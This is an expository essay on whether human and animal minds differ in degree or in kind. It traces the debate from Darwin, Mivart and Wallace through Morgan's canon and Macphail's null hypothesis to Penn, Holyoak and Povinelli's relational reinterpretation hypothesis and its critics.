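# Do Human and Animal Minds Differ in Degree or in Kind?

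## What does it mean to differ in degree or in kind?

Comparative psychology is the study of how the minds of different species are alike and how they differ. One of its oldest questions is whether human thinking is an enlarged version of what other animals do or includes something that no other animal has. In 1871 Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is one of degree and not of kind. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers still argue over that claim, partly because "degree" and "kind" can each mean more than one thing.

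### Two definitions

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, published a workable pair of definitions in 1985. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes them in full. A difference in kind, which Macphail called qualitative, is "the possession by one species of a mechanism that is absent in another". In a difference in degree, which he called quantitative, both species have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. A mechanism here is a way of processing information, such as linking two events that tend to occur together or keeping an image in mind after the object has gone. Two bicycles with different gears differ in degree, while a motorcycle differs from a bicycle in kind because it has an engine, even if a strong cyclist can keep up with it on a short hill.

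Macphail allowed "more efficiently" to mean either solving a problem faster or performing better once learning has levelled off, as Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) point out in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, an editorial for a collection of papers reassessing his work. The two measures can give different results, so whether species differ in degree depends on the measure chosen. Judged by final performance, birds and primates look comparable on tasks such as judging number and using tools, so there may be no difference between them even in degree. Judged by speed of learning, or by how flexibly an animal applies what it has learned, most of the contributors accepted that species do differ in degree.

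"Kind" raises a similar difficulty, because it depends on how finely we divide up the mechanisms. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, a review of the experimental literature, Laland and Seed (2021) allow that a case can be made for language as a uniquely human ability, but add that its components are confined neither to humans nor to language. Two psychologists who agree about every fact could therefore report either one difference in kind or several differences in degree, depending on whether they count language as a single mechanism or count its components. A claim that humans differ in kind is testable only if it specifies a mechanism narrow enough to look for in another animal.

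### Origin, mechanism and performance

Macphail's definitions are about mechanism. People also ask the question about evolutionary origin (did a trait develop gradually from something the ancestors already had?) and about performance (can an animal do a given task at all?). The same trait can differ in degree by one of these standards and in kind by another.

Suppose two animals have the same sort of short-term memory, but one can hold three items and the other five. Recognising the pattern ABAB in a run of sounds requires holding at least four. The animals differ only in degree in their mechanism but in kind in their performance, because the one with the smaller memory cannot recognise the pattern unless it finds some way round the limit. The difference could have a gradual origin, with the larger memory growing a little at a time over thousands of generations. A threshold effect occurs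 when a small increase in some quantity makes a new ability possible, as it does here.

Memory is a realistic example because researchers can find its mechanism in very different brains. Hahn and Rose (2020), in *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*, describe its signature as certain neurons that keep firing after a stimulus disappears, for as long as the animal needs the information. Experimenters have recorded this in mammals and birds. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, gave two carrion crows a memory test adapted from one for rhesus monkeys and estimated the crows' capacity at about four items, much the same as the monkeys'. They attribute the match to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits independently. So two species can perform alike and, as far as anyone can tell, use the same mechanism,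 even though their high capacity has separate origins.

Two species can also perform alike through different mechanisms. Both monkeys and pigeons can learn to respond to five items in a fixed order, A to E. Colombo and Scarf describe what happens when the animals then see only two of the items and have to respond to them in order. Monkeys take longer to start when the first item is further down the list, as if they were running through it from A, while pigeons start equally fast wherever it is. This looked like a sign that the pigeons had learned the list in some other way, perhaps without knowing the order of the middle items. But when the experimenters mixed the pair BC into sessions made up mostly of ordinary four-item lists, all four birds did well after only 16 such trials. They did know the order, and the earlier test had hidden this by moving them abruptly from whole lists to a jumble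 of pairs. Their uniform response times still need explaining, and Colombo and Scarf warn that "similar looking graphs do not imply similar underlying processes".

It is therefore risky to infer the mechanism behind an animal's performance, whether the animal succeeds or fails. It may succeed in an unexpected way, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Macphail's 1985 paper, *Vertebrate Intelligence*, starts from the difficulty of ruling out differences in perception or motivation, which comparative psychologists call contextual variables. Laland and Seed extend the worry to other mental abilities, because every test draws on several at once. An ape that fails a reasoning problem may have had too little memory or self-control to solve it.

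Experimenters occasionally manage to hold most of this constant. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) compares humans, macaques and crows on virtually the same number task. Subjects see a set of dots and, after a short delay, must respond only to a display with the same number. Their precision is measured by the Weber fraction, which is the smallest difference a subject can detect divided by the number it is being compared with, so a lower fraction means greater precision. For sets of 4 to 30 dots, two macaques averaged 0.55, which means they begin to tell 10 dots from about 15 or 16. Twenty adult humans, who saw the dots too briefly to count them, also averaged 0.55. Two crows averaged 1.42, so they would need about 24 dots to tell the difference from 10. Nieder notes that the crows faced easier comparisons and may not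 have been trying to be exact. On small sets, the gap between macaques and crows was much narrower, at 0.36 and 0.49.

The precision of this estimate clearly differs in degree between crows and macaques, but it does not differ between macaques and humans. Humans are still far better at arithmetic, so their advantage cannot come from a more precise estimate. The obvious candidate is counting with symbols, which the experiment prevented. This may be a difference in kind, in addition to an ability that humans and macaques share equally.

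Nieder also sees a difference in kind among animals, because only some primates and a few birds have learned to match any number on demand. This claim is weaker because species that haven't been tested might also be able to learn it. Nieder notes that nobody has trained rodents and many other vertebrates to do it. Macphail (1987) had set a stricter rule in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*: one cannot deny pigeons an ability that chimpanzees have shown until someone has made a convincing search for it in pigeons.

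### Living apes and a lost ancestor

The most important comparisons for human minds are with the other great apes: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. The last common ancestor of these three species was a population that lived several million years ago. Psychologists can't test that ancestor, so they have to infer what its mind was like from its descendants.

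If humans and all the other great apes share an ability, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from a common ancestor. If only humans have it, it probably arose on the human line after the split from chimpanzees and bonobos. The ability could also be older, and the other apes could have lost it. But gorillas and orangutans branched off earlier, so if they lack the ability too, this explanation requires three separate losses instead of a single gain on the human line.

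Macphail's discussion adds some conditions for using living species to infer how an ability evolved. Living species sit at the tips of a branching tree, and none is higher than another. A chimpanzee is not a human ancestor, and its line has been evolving for as long as the human one. Close relatives are generally the best guide to how an ability evolved, unless intelligence develops through the same steps in every lineage. The inference is also stronger when one species has everything the other has and something extra, since the simpler set may then resemble an earlier stage of the richer one. Crows and monkeys, for example, share a capacity of four items, but this does not show that their remote common ancestor had it.

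"Unique to humans" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a trait is found in no other species, or only that our close relatives lack it. Laland and Seed report little evidence that other primates can learn new vocal sounds, but bats, whales, elephants, seals, songbirds and parrots can. The capacity for vocal learning therefore changed after the human line split from the chimpanzee line, and it may well matter for speech, but it cannot by itself explain why human minds differ from those of parrots.

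A species may also be unique in its combination of traits, even if each trait exists in some other species. Laland and Seed take this view of humans. They find no single trait unique to humans that explains human performance on its own. Instead, they emphasise that abilities reinforce one another as a child grows. For instance, distinctively human ways of using tools appear only after language has emerged. On Macphail's definition, a new combination of old mechanisms is still a difference in degree, even if no other animal could match the combined performance.

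### Four models of the gap

Most positions in the dispute come close to one of four models, and each leads to different expectations about experiments.

On the **one scale** model, humans and other animals use the same mechanisms, and humans have more of whatever makes those mechanisms work well. Abilities should then rise and fall together from species to species, and apes should get part of the way on most human tasks. An ape that came close to humans on many tests but made no progress on one particular kind would be hard for this model to explain. An older version also ranked animals by how closely related they were to humans. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, lists that ranking among the preconceptions Macphail had criticised as untested. Crows with the memory capacity of monkeys are evidence against the ranking, but not against a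 single scale.

**One scale with thresholds** is the view that humans and other animals share the same mental mechanisms, but some abilities require a minimum amount of some quantity, such as memory. If this view is right, apes would fail certain tasks completely but should succeed when an experimenter makes those tasks less demanding, for example by shortening a sequence or giving them fewer things to keep track of. Humans should start to fail in the same way as apes when the tasks are demanding enough.

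On the **one new capacity** model, the human line acquired a single mechanism that other animals lack, and the rest of the human advantage follows from it. Macphail thought that no one had shown any difference in intellect among the other vertebrates, and he traced human superiority to a language-acquisition device, an inborn system for learning language. If this model is roughly right, reducing the load should not help apes with tasks that depend on the missing mechanism, and the human advantage should shrink or vanish on tasks that do not need it. Nieder's results with dots fit that pattern, but they are weak support because they come from a single task with two macaques.

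If humans have **several new capacities**, they have more than one mechanism that other animals lack, and those mechanisms arose separately. The usual candidates are language, imagining the future and understanding other minds. The human advantages should then be partly independent. For instance, children might acquire them at unrelated ages, and no single kind of training or increase in memory would bring an ape closer to all of them.

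Laland and Seed's account does not fit neatly into any of these. They describe humans as unusually strong in many areas, which are hard to place on one scale, and they propose no new mechanism that explains the difference alone. If these abilities interact to produce results that no other animal can reach, an outside observer would find it hard to tell their account from the threshold model.

All the models except the plain single scale imply a functional discontinuity, meaning a break in what the minds of living species can do. None of them requires a sudden evolutionary change, because a new mechanism can take a very long time to evolve.

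### The missing hominins

Hominins are humans and the extinct species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees and bonobos, including the Neanderthals. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argues that human and animal minds appear discontinuous because the other hominins died out. (An autapomorphy is a trait that sets one species apart from its relatives.) Comparing humans with chimpanzees leaves out these intermediate species. Laland and Seed similarly argue that humans would have looked less distinct 50,000 years ago, and that their ancestors would have looked less exceptional while other hominins were still alive.

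We can't infer the size of any single evolutionary step from the gap between living species. If a dozen intermediate species had survived, human abilities would look much less isolated, even though human minds would be the same. So the fact that no other living species comes close to us doesn't show that there must have been a leap.

All four models are compatible with a long line of intermediate species, so the existence of those species does not settle which model is right. The missing species might have had steadily larger memories, or a new mechanism might have appeared partway along the line, so that some species had it and others did not. Laland and Seed cite an argument by Dediu and Levinson that sophisticated language is probably half a million years old or more, and that humans inherited it from ancestors they shared with two extinct groups, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. If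 that is correct, Neanderthals would talk if they were alive today. But chimpanzees still would not, and there would still be a line between species with language and species without it.

Suddendorf wants psychologists to establish which traits humans share with other animals and which they do not, partly because the answer could help geneticists and neuroscientists. He does not present extinction as a reason to stop comparing them. He was answering a paper that traced the whole difference to a single trait, and he objected that its conclusion was premature.

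## What did Darwin claim, and who disagreed?

Darwin made his claim about degree and kind in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he argued that humans descend from other animals. The human mind was the hardest part of the case. He wrote that if animals had no mental powers, or had powers "of a wholly different nature" from ours, we could never have convinced ourselves that ours developed gradually. He therefore looked for each of our mental faculties in animals.

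### Darwin's inventory

Darwin looked for human mental faculties in other animals and reported finding most of them. He wrote that dogs showed jealousy and shame, and that monkeys kept peeping at snakes that terrified them. Dogs, cats, horses and even birds seemed to have vivid dreams, which he took as evidence of imagination. One of his own dogs obeyed him at once after he had been away for five years and two days.

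Darwin's evidence that animals can reason came largely from other people's reports. The naturalist Rengger gave his monkeys lumps of sugar wrapped in paper and sometimes put a live wasp inside. After one sting, the monkeys always held the packet to their ears before opening it. A hunter's retriever could not carry two wounded ducks across a stream together, so she killed one, though she had never harmed a bird before, took the other across and came back for the dead one.

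Darwin called the mental gap between apes and humans "immense". He suggested that an ape that could judge its own case fairly would admit that it could crack nuts with a stone but had no thought of shaping the stone into a tool, let alone of solving a mathematical problem. He also accepted that only humans have articulate language. But he thought the gap between an ape and a lamprey, one of the lowest fishes, was much wider, and that "numberless gradations" filled it.

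Where animals lacked an ability, Darwin looked for small steps that could have led to it. The Duke of Argyll had argued that making a tool for a special purpose puts an immeasurable gulf between humans and animals. Darwin answered with John Lubbock's suggestion that the first people to use flints would have splintered some by accident and then used the sharp pieces. From there it would have been a short step to breaking flints on purpose.

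### Does gradual descent imply a difference of degree?

Steps like these make gradual evolution believable, but something that evolves gradually can still end up different in kind. Bats have working wings and descend from mammals that had none, though no generation need have differed much from the one before. A new mental mechanism could have arisen in the human lineage in the same way.

The comparison with the lamprey has the same limitation. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks the human mind is too remarkable to have evolved, because evolution had apparently already produced a larger difference. But apes may well have mechanisms that lampreys lack. The gradations Darwin pointed to also lie between fish and apes, but the disputed gap is between apes and humans. Among humans, he ranked peoples from "savages" up to Newton. That racial hierarchy has no scientific standing, and his own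 experience counted against it. Three Fuegians who had lived in England and sailed with him on the *Beagle* struck him as closely resembling Europeans in most of their mental faculties.

Darwin's inventory is a better argument than his appeal to gradations because it is about the faculties themselves. If dogs can reason, then the ability to reason alone can't be what separates us from them. But "reason" could mean several things, and James Angell complained in *The Influence of Darwin on Psychology* (1909) that Darwin made no special effort to define his categories. Darwin had even taken a dog's excited response to "Where is it?" as a sign of something like an abstract idea. Angell wrote that animal psychologists by then could only find this interpretation amusing.

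Darwin also had a fallback in case abstraction and self-consciousness turned out to be peculiar to humans. He wrote that they might be incidental results of other highly advanced faculties, which in turn came mainly from using a highly developed language. This is close to the idea of a threshold effect. In the second edition he called it "extremely doubtful" that such powers were peculiar to humans, but he kept the fallback. His claim that human and animal minds differ in degree therefore allowed for abilities that no ape has. This matters for later critics such as Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, who argued in 2008 that he was mistaken.

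The claim about degree does not depend on evolution. Lewis H. Morgan, an American who later became an anthropologist, made a similar claim in an 1843 magazine essay, "Mind or Instinct". He argued that whatever remembers, abstracts, imagines and reasons is a mind, and that what people call instinct does all four. A beaver choosing where to build a dam, for instance, has to consider the stream's width, depth and current separately. Morgan concluded that humans and animals share one intellectual principle, developed to different extents, but he thought God had created them that way.

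### Mivart's missing *x*

In July 1871 the zoologist St George Mivart published a long anonymous attack on Darwin's book in the *Quarterly Review*. Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley noted in *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871) that the reviewer's arguments closely resembled those Mivart had published under his own name.

Mivart allowed that if other animals had evolved, the human body probably had too, but he objected to Darwin's treatment of the mind. To Mivart, Darwin seemed to assume that two things with some features in common cannot differ fundamentally. Because humans are animals, Mivart expected them to share memory, emotion and sensation with other animals. He compared Darwin's reasoning to declaring *a* and *a* + *x* equal by neglecting the *x*.

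To define *x*, Mivart divided the work of the nervous system into six kinds. He granted animals reflexes, sensation, the perception of objects, and the association of perceptions with one another. He reserved self-consciousness and reason for humans, and defined reason as reflecting on our perceptions and asking what they are and why. His test for whether two faculties differ in kind was whether a creature could have one "in perfection" without that implying that it had the other.

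The words "in perfection" matter because of possible threshold effects. If enough memory and association would eventually produce reasoning, a creature with perfect memory and association could reason, and by Mivart's test the difference would be only one of degree. Mivart denied that any amount would be enough. This was his real disagreement with Darwin, and neither man had a way to test it.

Mivart argued that Darwin's examples did not require reason. He thought Rengger's monkeys had simply come to associate folded paper with a noise and a sting, which is convincing. He thought the interruption to the retriever's routine had revived an inherited instinct to kill prey that training normally suppressed. That explains why she killed a duck, but not why she did it when killing one would solve her problem.

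He argued less convincingly that if animals had even the germs of reason, these would have developed into something unmistakable by now. This assumes that reason would have been as useful in other lineages as it was in ours.

Mivart thought morality mattered even more than intellect. Darwin had proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect approached ours. Such an animal would enjoy company and feel sympathy. With a good enough memory, it would also keep recalling times when a brief desire, such as hunger, had overcome its more lasting social feelings, and this would make it miserable. Language would then let the community express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them. Darwin imagined a swallow that migrates and leaves her chicks to die, and thought she would feel agonising remorse if she could not stop picturing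 them.

Mivart replied that even agony would not make the swallow moral, because she would also have to judge that she ought not to have left. He described a struggling father who gives up his property after discovering that it belongs to someone else. The man may suffer for years and still judge that he did right. A glutton may bitterly regret a sauce that gave him indigestion without thinking he did anything wrong. The examples show that a moral judgement is more than a strong or lasting feeling. They count less against Darwin's full proposal, which also required an intellect close to the human one. Mivart called that part a truism if it meant only that a creature with a human intellect would perceive whatever humans perceive, including right and wrong. So the argument about morality depends on where that intellect came from.

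### Wallace on mathematics and music

Alfred Russel Wallace had arrived at the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, which made his dissent more awkward. According to Angell, Wallace was willing to suppose that the human mind had developed alongside the body, but not that natural selection could have produced it. He thought selection could sharpen the eye and ear or improve the memory for past dangers, but could not explain a talent for mathematics or music, because neither seemed to help anyone survive. Wallace concluded that humans have a spiritual essence not inherited from animals. He added that this break should not seem absurd, because nature already contained two others, one between lifeless matter and living things and another between living things and conscious ones.

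Huxley pointed out that Wallace and Mivart disagreed on a good deal. But in an 1876 review of Mivart's *Lessons from Nature*, Wallace called the book a "very powerful criticism" of the evolutionists' philosophy.

Angell replied to Wallace that a talent can be useless to its owner but still valuable to the group, which will then encourage it. Under Darwin's fallback, mathematical ability could instead be a by-product of faculties that evolved because they were useful. Either explanation would allow an ability with no survival value to have a natural origin. In any case, Wallace's argument was about what caused mathematical ability, so even if he had been right about natural selection, it would not follow that mathematics depends on a mechanism that apes lack.

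### Romanes and the burden of proof

Darwin's younger colleague George Romanes also defended continuity. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882) he gathered a large collection of reports of clever animals, many of them anecdotes from other observers. In *Mental Evolution in Man* (1888) he drew on his earlier work to credit animals with 23 emotions, from fear and surprise to shame, deceitfulness and a sense of the ludicrous. The list included every human emotion except those related to religion, morality and the sublime.

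He also gave four reasons to expect continuity before looking at any particular animal:

- Evolution had been continuous everywhere else in nature, so a break at the last step was unlikely.
- Every human mind grows gradually from nothing in infancy, without a sudden leap.
- A growing child passes through stages that match the levels reached by different animals.
- Human intelligence has developed steadily over the history of the species.

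Romanes concluded that anyone who believed in a break between human and animal minds had to prove it. Mivart had put the burden of proof on Darwin, arguing that intuition, ethics and religion all favoured a difference in kind.

Romanes's reasons, like Darwin's gradations, support a gradual origin but do not rule out a difference in kind. A child learns to talk over several years, but a five-year-old can do something that a newborn cannot. Romanes partly acknowledged this when he wrote that human intelligence develops gradually "whether or not" it differs from animal intelligence in kind. He also accepted that humans have faculties above the highest level any animal reaches, and that the controversy would depend on whether conceptual thought could have grown out of something non-conceptual.

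### Morgan's canon

An anecdote usually describes what an animal did and leaves out how it learned to do it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, that could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Lloyd Morgan had watched Tony first do it by accident, while looking out through the railings, and then gradually become quicker at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

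C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for interpreting animal behavior, now called Morgan's canon, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). He wrote that we may never interpret an action as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". For example, if trial and error is enough to explain how Morgan's dog Tony opens a gate, we should not credit the dog with understanding the latch.

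Mivart had used a similar rule in 1871, when he said that we should not add causes where known ones are sufficient, and he concluded that animals have no reason. The canon does not support that conclusion, because it only tests whether an action shows a higher faculty, and an animal may have a faculty that the action does not show. Lloyd Morgan later clarified that we may explain an action by a higher faculty if we have independent evidence that the animal has it. How strictly to apply the rule to apes is still disputed.

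### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s Macphail applied a similar caution to comparisons between species. His null hypothesis, to be held until someone disproved it, was that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates", except for humans. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall list the claims that went with it: that learning mechanisms are general and did not evolve to suit particular species, that forming associations accounts for most intelligent behaviour, that contextual variables can explain why one species does better than another on a test, and that humans are the exception because of their language-acquisition device.

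Darwin thought the mental gap between lampreys and apes was wider than the gap between apes and humans, whereas Macphail saw no gap among the other vertebrates and a break between them and us. In this respect Macphail was closer to Mivart, who had also been struck by how little animals' intelligence varied with their bodily structure, although Macphail needed only an evolved language device to explain why humans were different.

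Most of the psychologists who commented on his 1987 paper disliked the idea. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called it an "epitaph" for comparative cognition. A collection of papers reassessing it in 2020 and 2021 was much more favorable. According to the collection's editors, virtually all the contributors agreed that non-human animals do not differ from one another in kind, though most accepted differences in degree.

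Colombo and Scarf describe an apparent difference in kind that disappeared when experimenters changed the training. In a matching test, an animal sees a sample and has to choose the item that is the same. Monkeys that learned to do this with two items could then match some new ones, but pigeons in early experiments generally could not, as if they had only memorised the correct responses. When experimenters trained pigeons with three items and made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, their performance on new items was indistinguishable from the monkeys'. Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ in how much help they need from the experimenter, which is a difference in degree.

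The verdict on differences in kind deserves some caution. The three editors wrote or co-wrote several of the papers they summarised. They also counted Nieder's paper as support, although Nieder saw a difference in kind among animals. It is also hard to see what would refute the null hypothesis, because a sceptic can always suggest another contextual variable. Macphail himself admitted that there is "no finite catalogue" of them. Some contributors recommended Bayesian statistics, which can help distinguish evidence that two species are alike from too little data.

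The editors suggested that Macphail had been too cautious about humans. They cited Michael Corballis, who, like Laland and Seed, held that other animals share components of language. But humans could still have a mechanism that other animals lack, and Colombo and Scarf deliberately left humans out of their comparison.

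## What is the modern case for a difference in kind?

Mivart thought humans had some mental ability beyond memory and association, but he defined it too broadly for anyone to test. In 2008 the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli proposed a narrower candidate in *Darwin's mistake*. They argued that only humans can reason about higher-order relations, or relations between relations, and that much of what is distinctive about human language, logic and understanding of other minds depends on this ability. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 24 commentaries, many hostile, and a reply.

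### Perceived relations and abstract roles

Penn and colleagues accept that many species remember particular events, keep track of who outranks whom and use tools flexibly, and they reject the idea that animals merely link stimuli with responses. But they think animals reason only about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another or one baboon threatening another.

Humans can treat a relation as an example of something more abstract. Preschool children understand that a bird in its nest is like a dog in its doghouse, even though the two don't look much alike, because each animal is in its home. "Home" here is a role that very different things can play in a relation. "Mother" can also be a role. An animal might recognise mothers by their sex and how they treat infants, whereas a person can define a mother by her place in a family and work out that a parent's mother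 is a grandmother.

According to the relational reinterpretation hypothesis, humans and other animals perceive the same basic relations, but humans have an additional system that reinterprets them in terms of roles. Penn and colleagues reviewed experiments on many abilities, including judging sameness and reasoning about hidden causes, and thought animals showed the same limit in all of them.

One example is an experiment by Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues. Seven chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model of a room or enclosure, and then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six of them did better than chance. But each hiding place was a distinctive object with a matching miniature, so the chimpanzees only needed to link the two objects. When the hiding places differed only in position, two of the seven did better than chance. Penn and colleagues object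 that even those two might have learned to link four positions in the model with four in the enclosure, because the experimenters never moved the hiding places.

Kuhlmeier and Elizabeth Hallinan replied in a commentary that three-year-old children also succeed with distinctive hiding places and fail with identical ones. Children can rely on position alone only by the age of five. Hallinan and Kuhlmeier conclude that chimpanzees are partway along a continuum. The results could also mean that children acquire a new mechanism between three and five, so they don't settle the matter. But the results do show a double standard, because Penn and colleagues had credited three-year-olds with the ability.

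Scrub-jays, which hide food and steal from one another, are a harder case. In one experiment, jays hid food in two trays, each in view of a different bird. When one of those birds was present later, they tended to move the food that it had seen them hide. The jays may have understood what the other bird knew, but Penn and colleagues point out that they could have followed a simple rule of moving any food that a competitor had faced. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, who had worked on the jay experiments, replied that jays that had stolen food in the past moved their own food after being watched, but jays that had only seen others hide food did not. Emery and Clayton think the thieves expected other birds to behave as they had. The simple rule doesn't predict this difference unless jays learn the rule only by stealing.

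Penn and colleagues say there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of higher-order reasoning in animals. Arguments like the one about the jays can't support such a strong claim because, as with Morgan's canon, a simpler explanation of an animal's success doesn't show that the animal lacks the ability. To show that, we need tests that animals can't pass without the ability, and failures on those tests that have no other explanation.

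### Physical symbol systems

Penn and colleagues describe the extra human ability by comparing minds to a physical symbol system, an idea they take from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence. Such a system combines separate symbols into structures, and changes those structures by rules that depend on their form rather than their subject. For example, it might contain this rule for any transitive relation *R*:

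*R*(*a*, *b*) and *R*(*b*, *c*) imply *R*(*a*, *c*).

If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, the system can conclude that Ann is taller than Carl. The same rule works for "older than" and "heavier than", even if Ann, Ben and Carl are new to the system.

Penn and colleagues don't think the brain literally works like this. Human reasoning depends on content as well as form, and we lose track of long arguments. They mean that our behaviour often comes close to what a physical symbol system would produce, much as someone doing long division on paper comes close to a calculator. They then take the features of such a system one at a time and ask whether other animals have them:

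| Feature | Example | Do other animals have it, according to Penn and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, lasting representations | Updating the memory of one food store without disturbing the others | Yes |
| Thoughts made from reusable parts | Representing A as dominating B, or B as dominating A | Yes, in some form |
| Roles separate from whatever fills them | Treating "tool" as a role that objects of any appearance can play | No evidence |
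| Reasoning about how relations are connected | Understanding how "mother of" bears on "grandmother of" | No evidence |
| Inferences that apply to any subject | Using the rule about *R* for height, age and weight | No evidence |

This is why Penn and colleagues, who reject Darwin's claim that the difference is one of degree, also say that humans and animals differ in the degree to which they approximate a physical symbol system. Edward Wasserman, who studies relational learning in pigeons, asked whether they could hold both positions. I think they can, given Macphail's definitions. A mind can have more or fewer of the features in the table, so the overall resemblance is a matter of degree. But if animals entirely lack the mechanism behind one of those features, that is a difference in kind.

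In *Darwin's triumph*, their reply to the commentaries, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) agreed with Suddendorf that there would be no gap if the intermediate species had survived. They concluded that their view was closer to Darwin's than many of their contemporaries' views were. That conclusion is fair to Darwin's fallback position, which allowed for abilities that only humans have, but it makes their disagreement with him smaller than the title of their original article suggests.

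### Why "John loves Mary" is a hard thought to represent

Suppose a mind represents a thought by switching on a unit for each thing the thought is about. It would switch on the same three units, *John*, *Mary* and *loves*, for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it couldn't tell the two thoughts apart. Adding units for the roles *lover* and *beloved* wouldn't help, because both thoughts include both roles. The mind also needs to represent who plays which role, which is called role–filler binding.

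One solution is to use a single unit for each combination, such as *John-as-lover* and *Mary-as-beloved*. This distinguishes the two thoughts, but nothing connects *John-as-lover* with *John-as-beloved* or *Mary-as-lover*. A mind with only these units would struggle to apply what it knew about lovers in general to a new person. To do that, it has to represent the role and the person separately and join them temporarily.

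John Hummel and Holyoak designed a computer model called LISA that does this by timing. LISA is a symbolic-connectionist model, which means it uses a network of simple, neuron-like units to imitate some of what a symbol system can do. When it represents "John loves Mary", the units for *John* and *lover* fire together, then the units for *Mary* and *beloved* fire together, and the two pairs keep alternating. For "Mary loves John", the same four units fire, but *Mary* fires with *lover* and *John* with *beloved*. LISA also has a simpler system, which uses combined units to store thoughts in long-term memory. Penn and colleagues suggest that something like this storage system might be enough to explain what animals can do, and that the more flexible binding by timing evolved in the human line.

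Penn and colleagues expect an animal that can represent A dominating B to be able to represent the reverse, so telling "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" is not itself the proposed dividing line. Louis Herman and colleagues taught a dolphin called Akeakamai a gestural language in which the order of two object signs indicated which object to take to the other. When a trainer pointed at two objects instead of using their signs, she applied the same ordering rule without further training. She could evidently assign either role to different objects. But both roles belonged to a single, visible relation, so this doesn't show that she could recognise the same roles in relations that look nothing alike.

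LISA shows that a network of neuron-like units can bind roles to fillers, but it isn't evidence that human brains do it this way or that animal brains can't. José Luis Bermúdez complained that the hypothesis redescribes the human ability without explaining why animals lack it. Derek Bickerton, a linguist, compared the hypothesis to saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive property", and asked what evolutionary pressures had produced the new system only in humans. Penn and colleagues had admitted in the original article that they had no complete answer, and no biologically plausible model of an animal mind to compare with LISA.

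### Could language or culture explain the gap?

Bickerton thought words came first and gave humans the right sort of mental units for reasoning. Penn and colleagues accept that language greatly improves human thinking but deny that it accounts for the whole difference. They cite a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language, who could not produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief" and "want". He still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other people's minds.

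This case shows that an adult can reason about these things without using sentences at the time. It doesn't show that he could have learned to do so without language, since he had language before he lost it. Deaf children of hearing parents are more informative, because some grow up without a conventional language. Penn and colleagues point out that such children often invent gestural languages with a complex structure. But Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie report that a group of these children in Turkey had apparently not invented consistent terms for spatial relations. When asked to match positions in two three-tiered arrays, they did much worse than hearing children who had done as well as them on a simpler spatial task.

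Gentner and Christie also describe an experiment in which preschoolers did better on this kind of task when they heard words like "top", "middle" and "bottom". The children still had the advantage days later, without hearing the words again. Gentner and Christie conclude that humans are born with an unusual capacity for relational thought but need language and culture to realise it fully.

Apes and other animals have had language training too, some for many years. Penn and colleagues argue that none has mastered grammar, and that symbol training has not made animals better at reasoning about higher-order relations. Gentner and Christie dispute the second point, citing chimpanzees' results on relational match-to-sample tests. The first point is enough to show that exposure to language can't be the whole explanation, and that something else must allow children to learn a language when extensively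 trained animals do not.

Gary Lupyan suggests that humans might have better memory, imitation, shared attention and ability to learn sequences, rather than a special system for roles. These differences in degree could have allowed our ancestors to invent language and other symbol systems, which then made new kinds of reasoning possible. On this view, a child who survived alone on a desert island might not reason very differently from another ape. Penn and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule this out, because nearly every human they discuss grew up among people who used symbols.

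Culture could also turn a small difference between minds into a large difference in what they achieve. Arthur Markman and Hunt Stilwell give the example of a rock used to crack a nut. Someone who thinks of the rock as filling the role of "breaker" can look for better breakers, and the next generation can improve on those. Markman and Stilwell agree with Penn and colleagues that relational reasoning comes first, but their example shows why we can infer little about the size of the original mental difference from the size of the gap between human and ape technology.

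### Have animals had the right experience?

Wasserman pointed out that newborn humans show no sign of reasoning about higher-order relations either. They grow into adults who do, but psychologists don't know which experiences they need. If we gave pigeons the equivalent experiences, they might get further than they have so far. Allen Gardner, who raised chimpanzees in homelike conditions and taught them signs, objected to comparing caged chimpanzees with children from suburban homes. He said his chimpanzees learned signs in patterns similar to children's, though more slowly, and were still improving after five years.

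The animal language projects are Penn and colleagues' best evidence against this objection, because some of those animals had long and intensive contact with people. But the projects can't rule out every kind of experience that might help. Wasserman also complained that Penn and colleagues had not described a test that would change their minds. They replied by proposing a set of experiments that don't require language, and said they were "happy to be hostage to empirical fortune". These experiments make the hypothesis easier to test, but if animals failed them, we still wouldn't know whether different training could have helped.

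### One mechanism, several, or more capacity?

Penn and colleagues inferred a single mechanism from the pattern of animals' failures. They argued that if animals meet the same limit in tool use, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, humans probably did not overcome it separately in each area. Suddendorf agreed that the limits looked similar, but noted that other researchers had already proposed different single traits to explain them, including recursion and the ability to represent a representation as such. Nobody had shown that a single trait was responsible.

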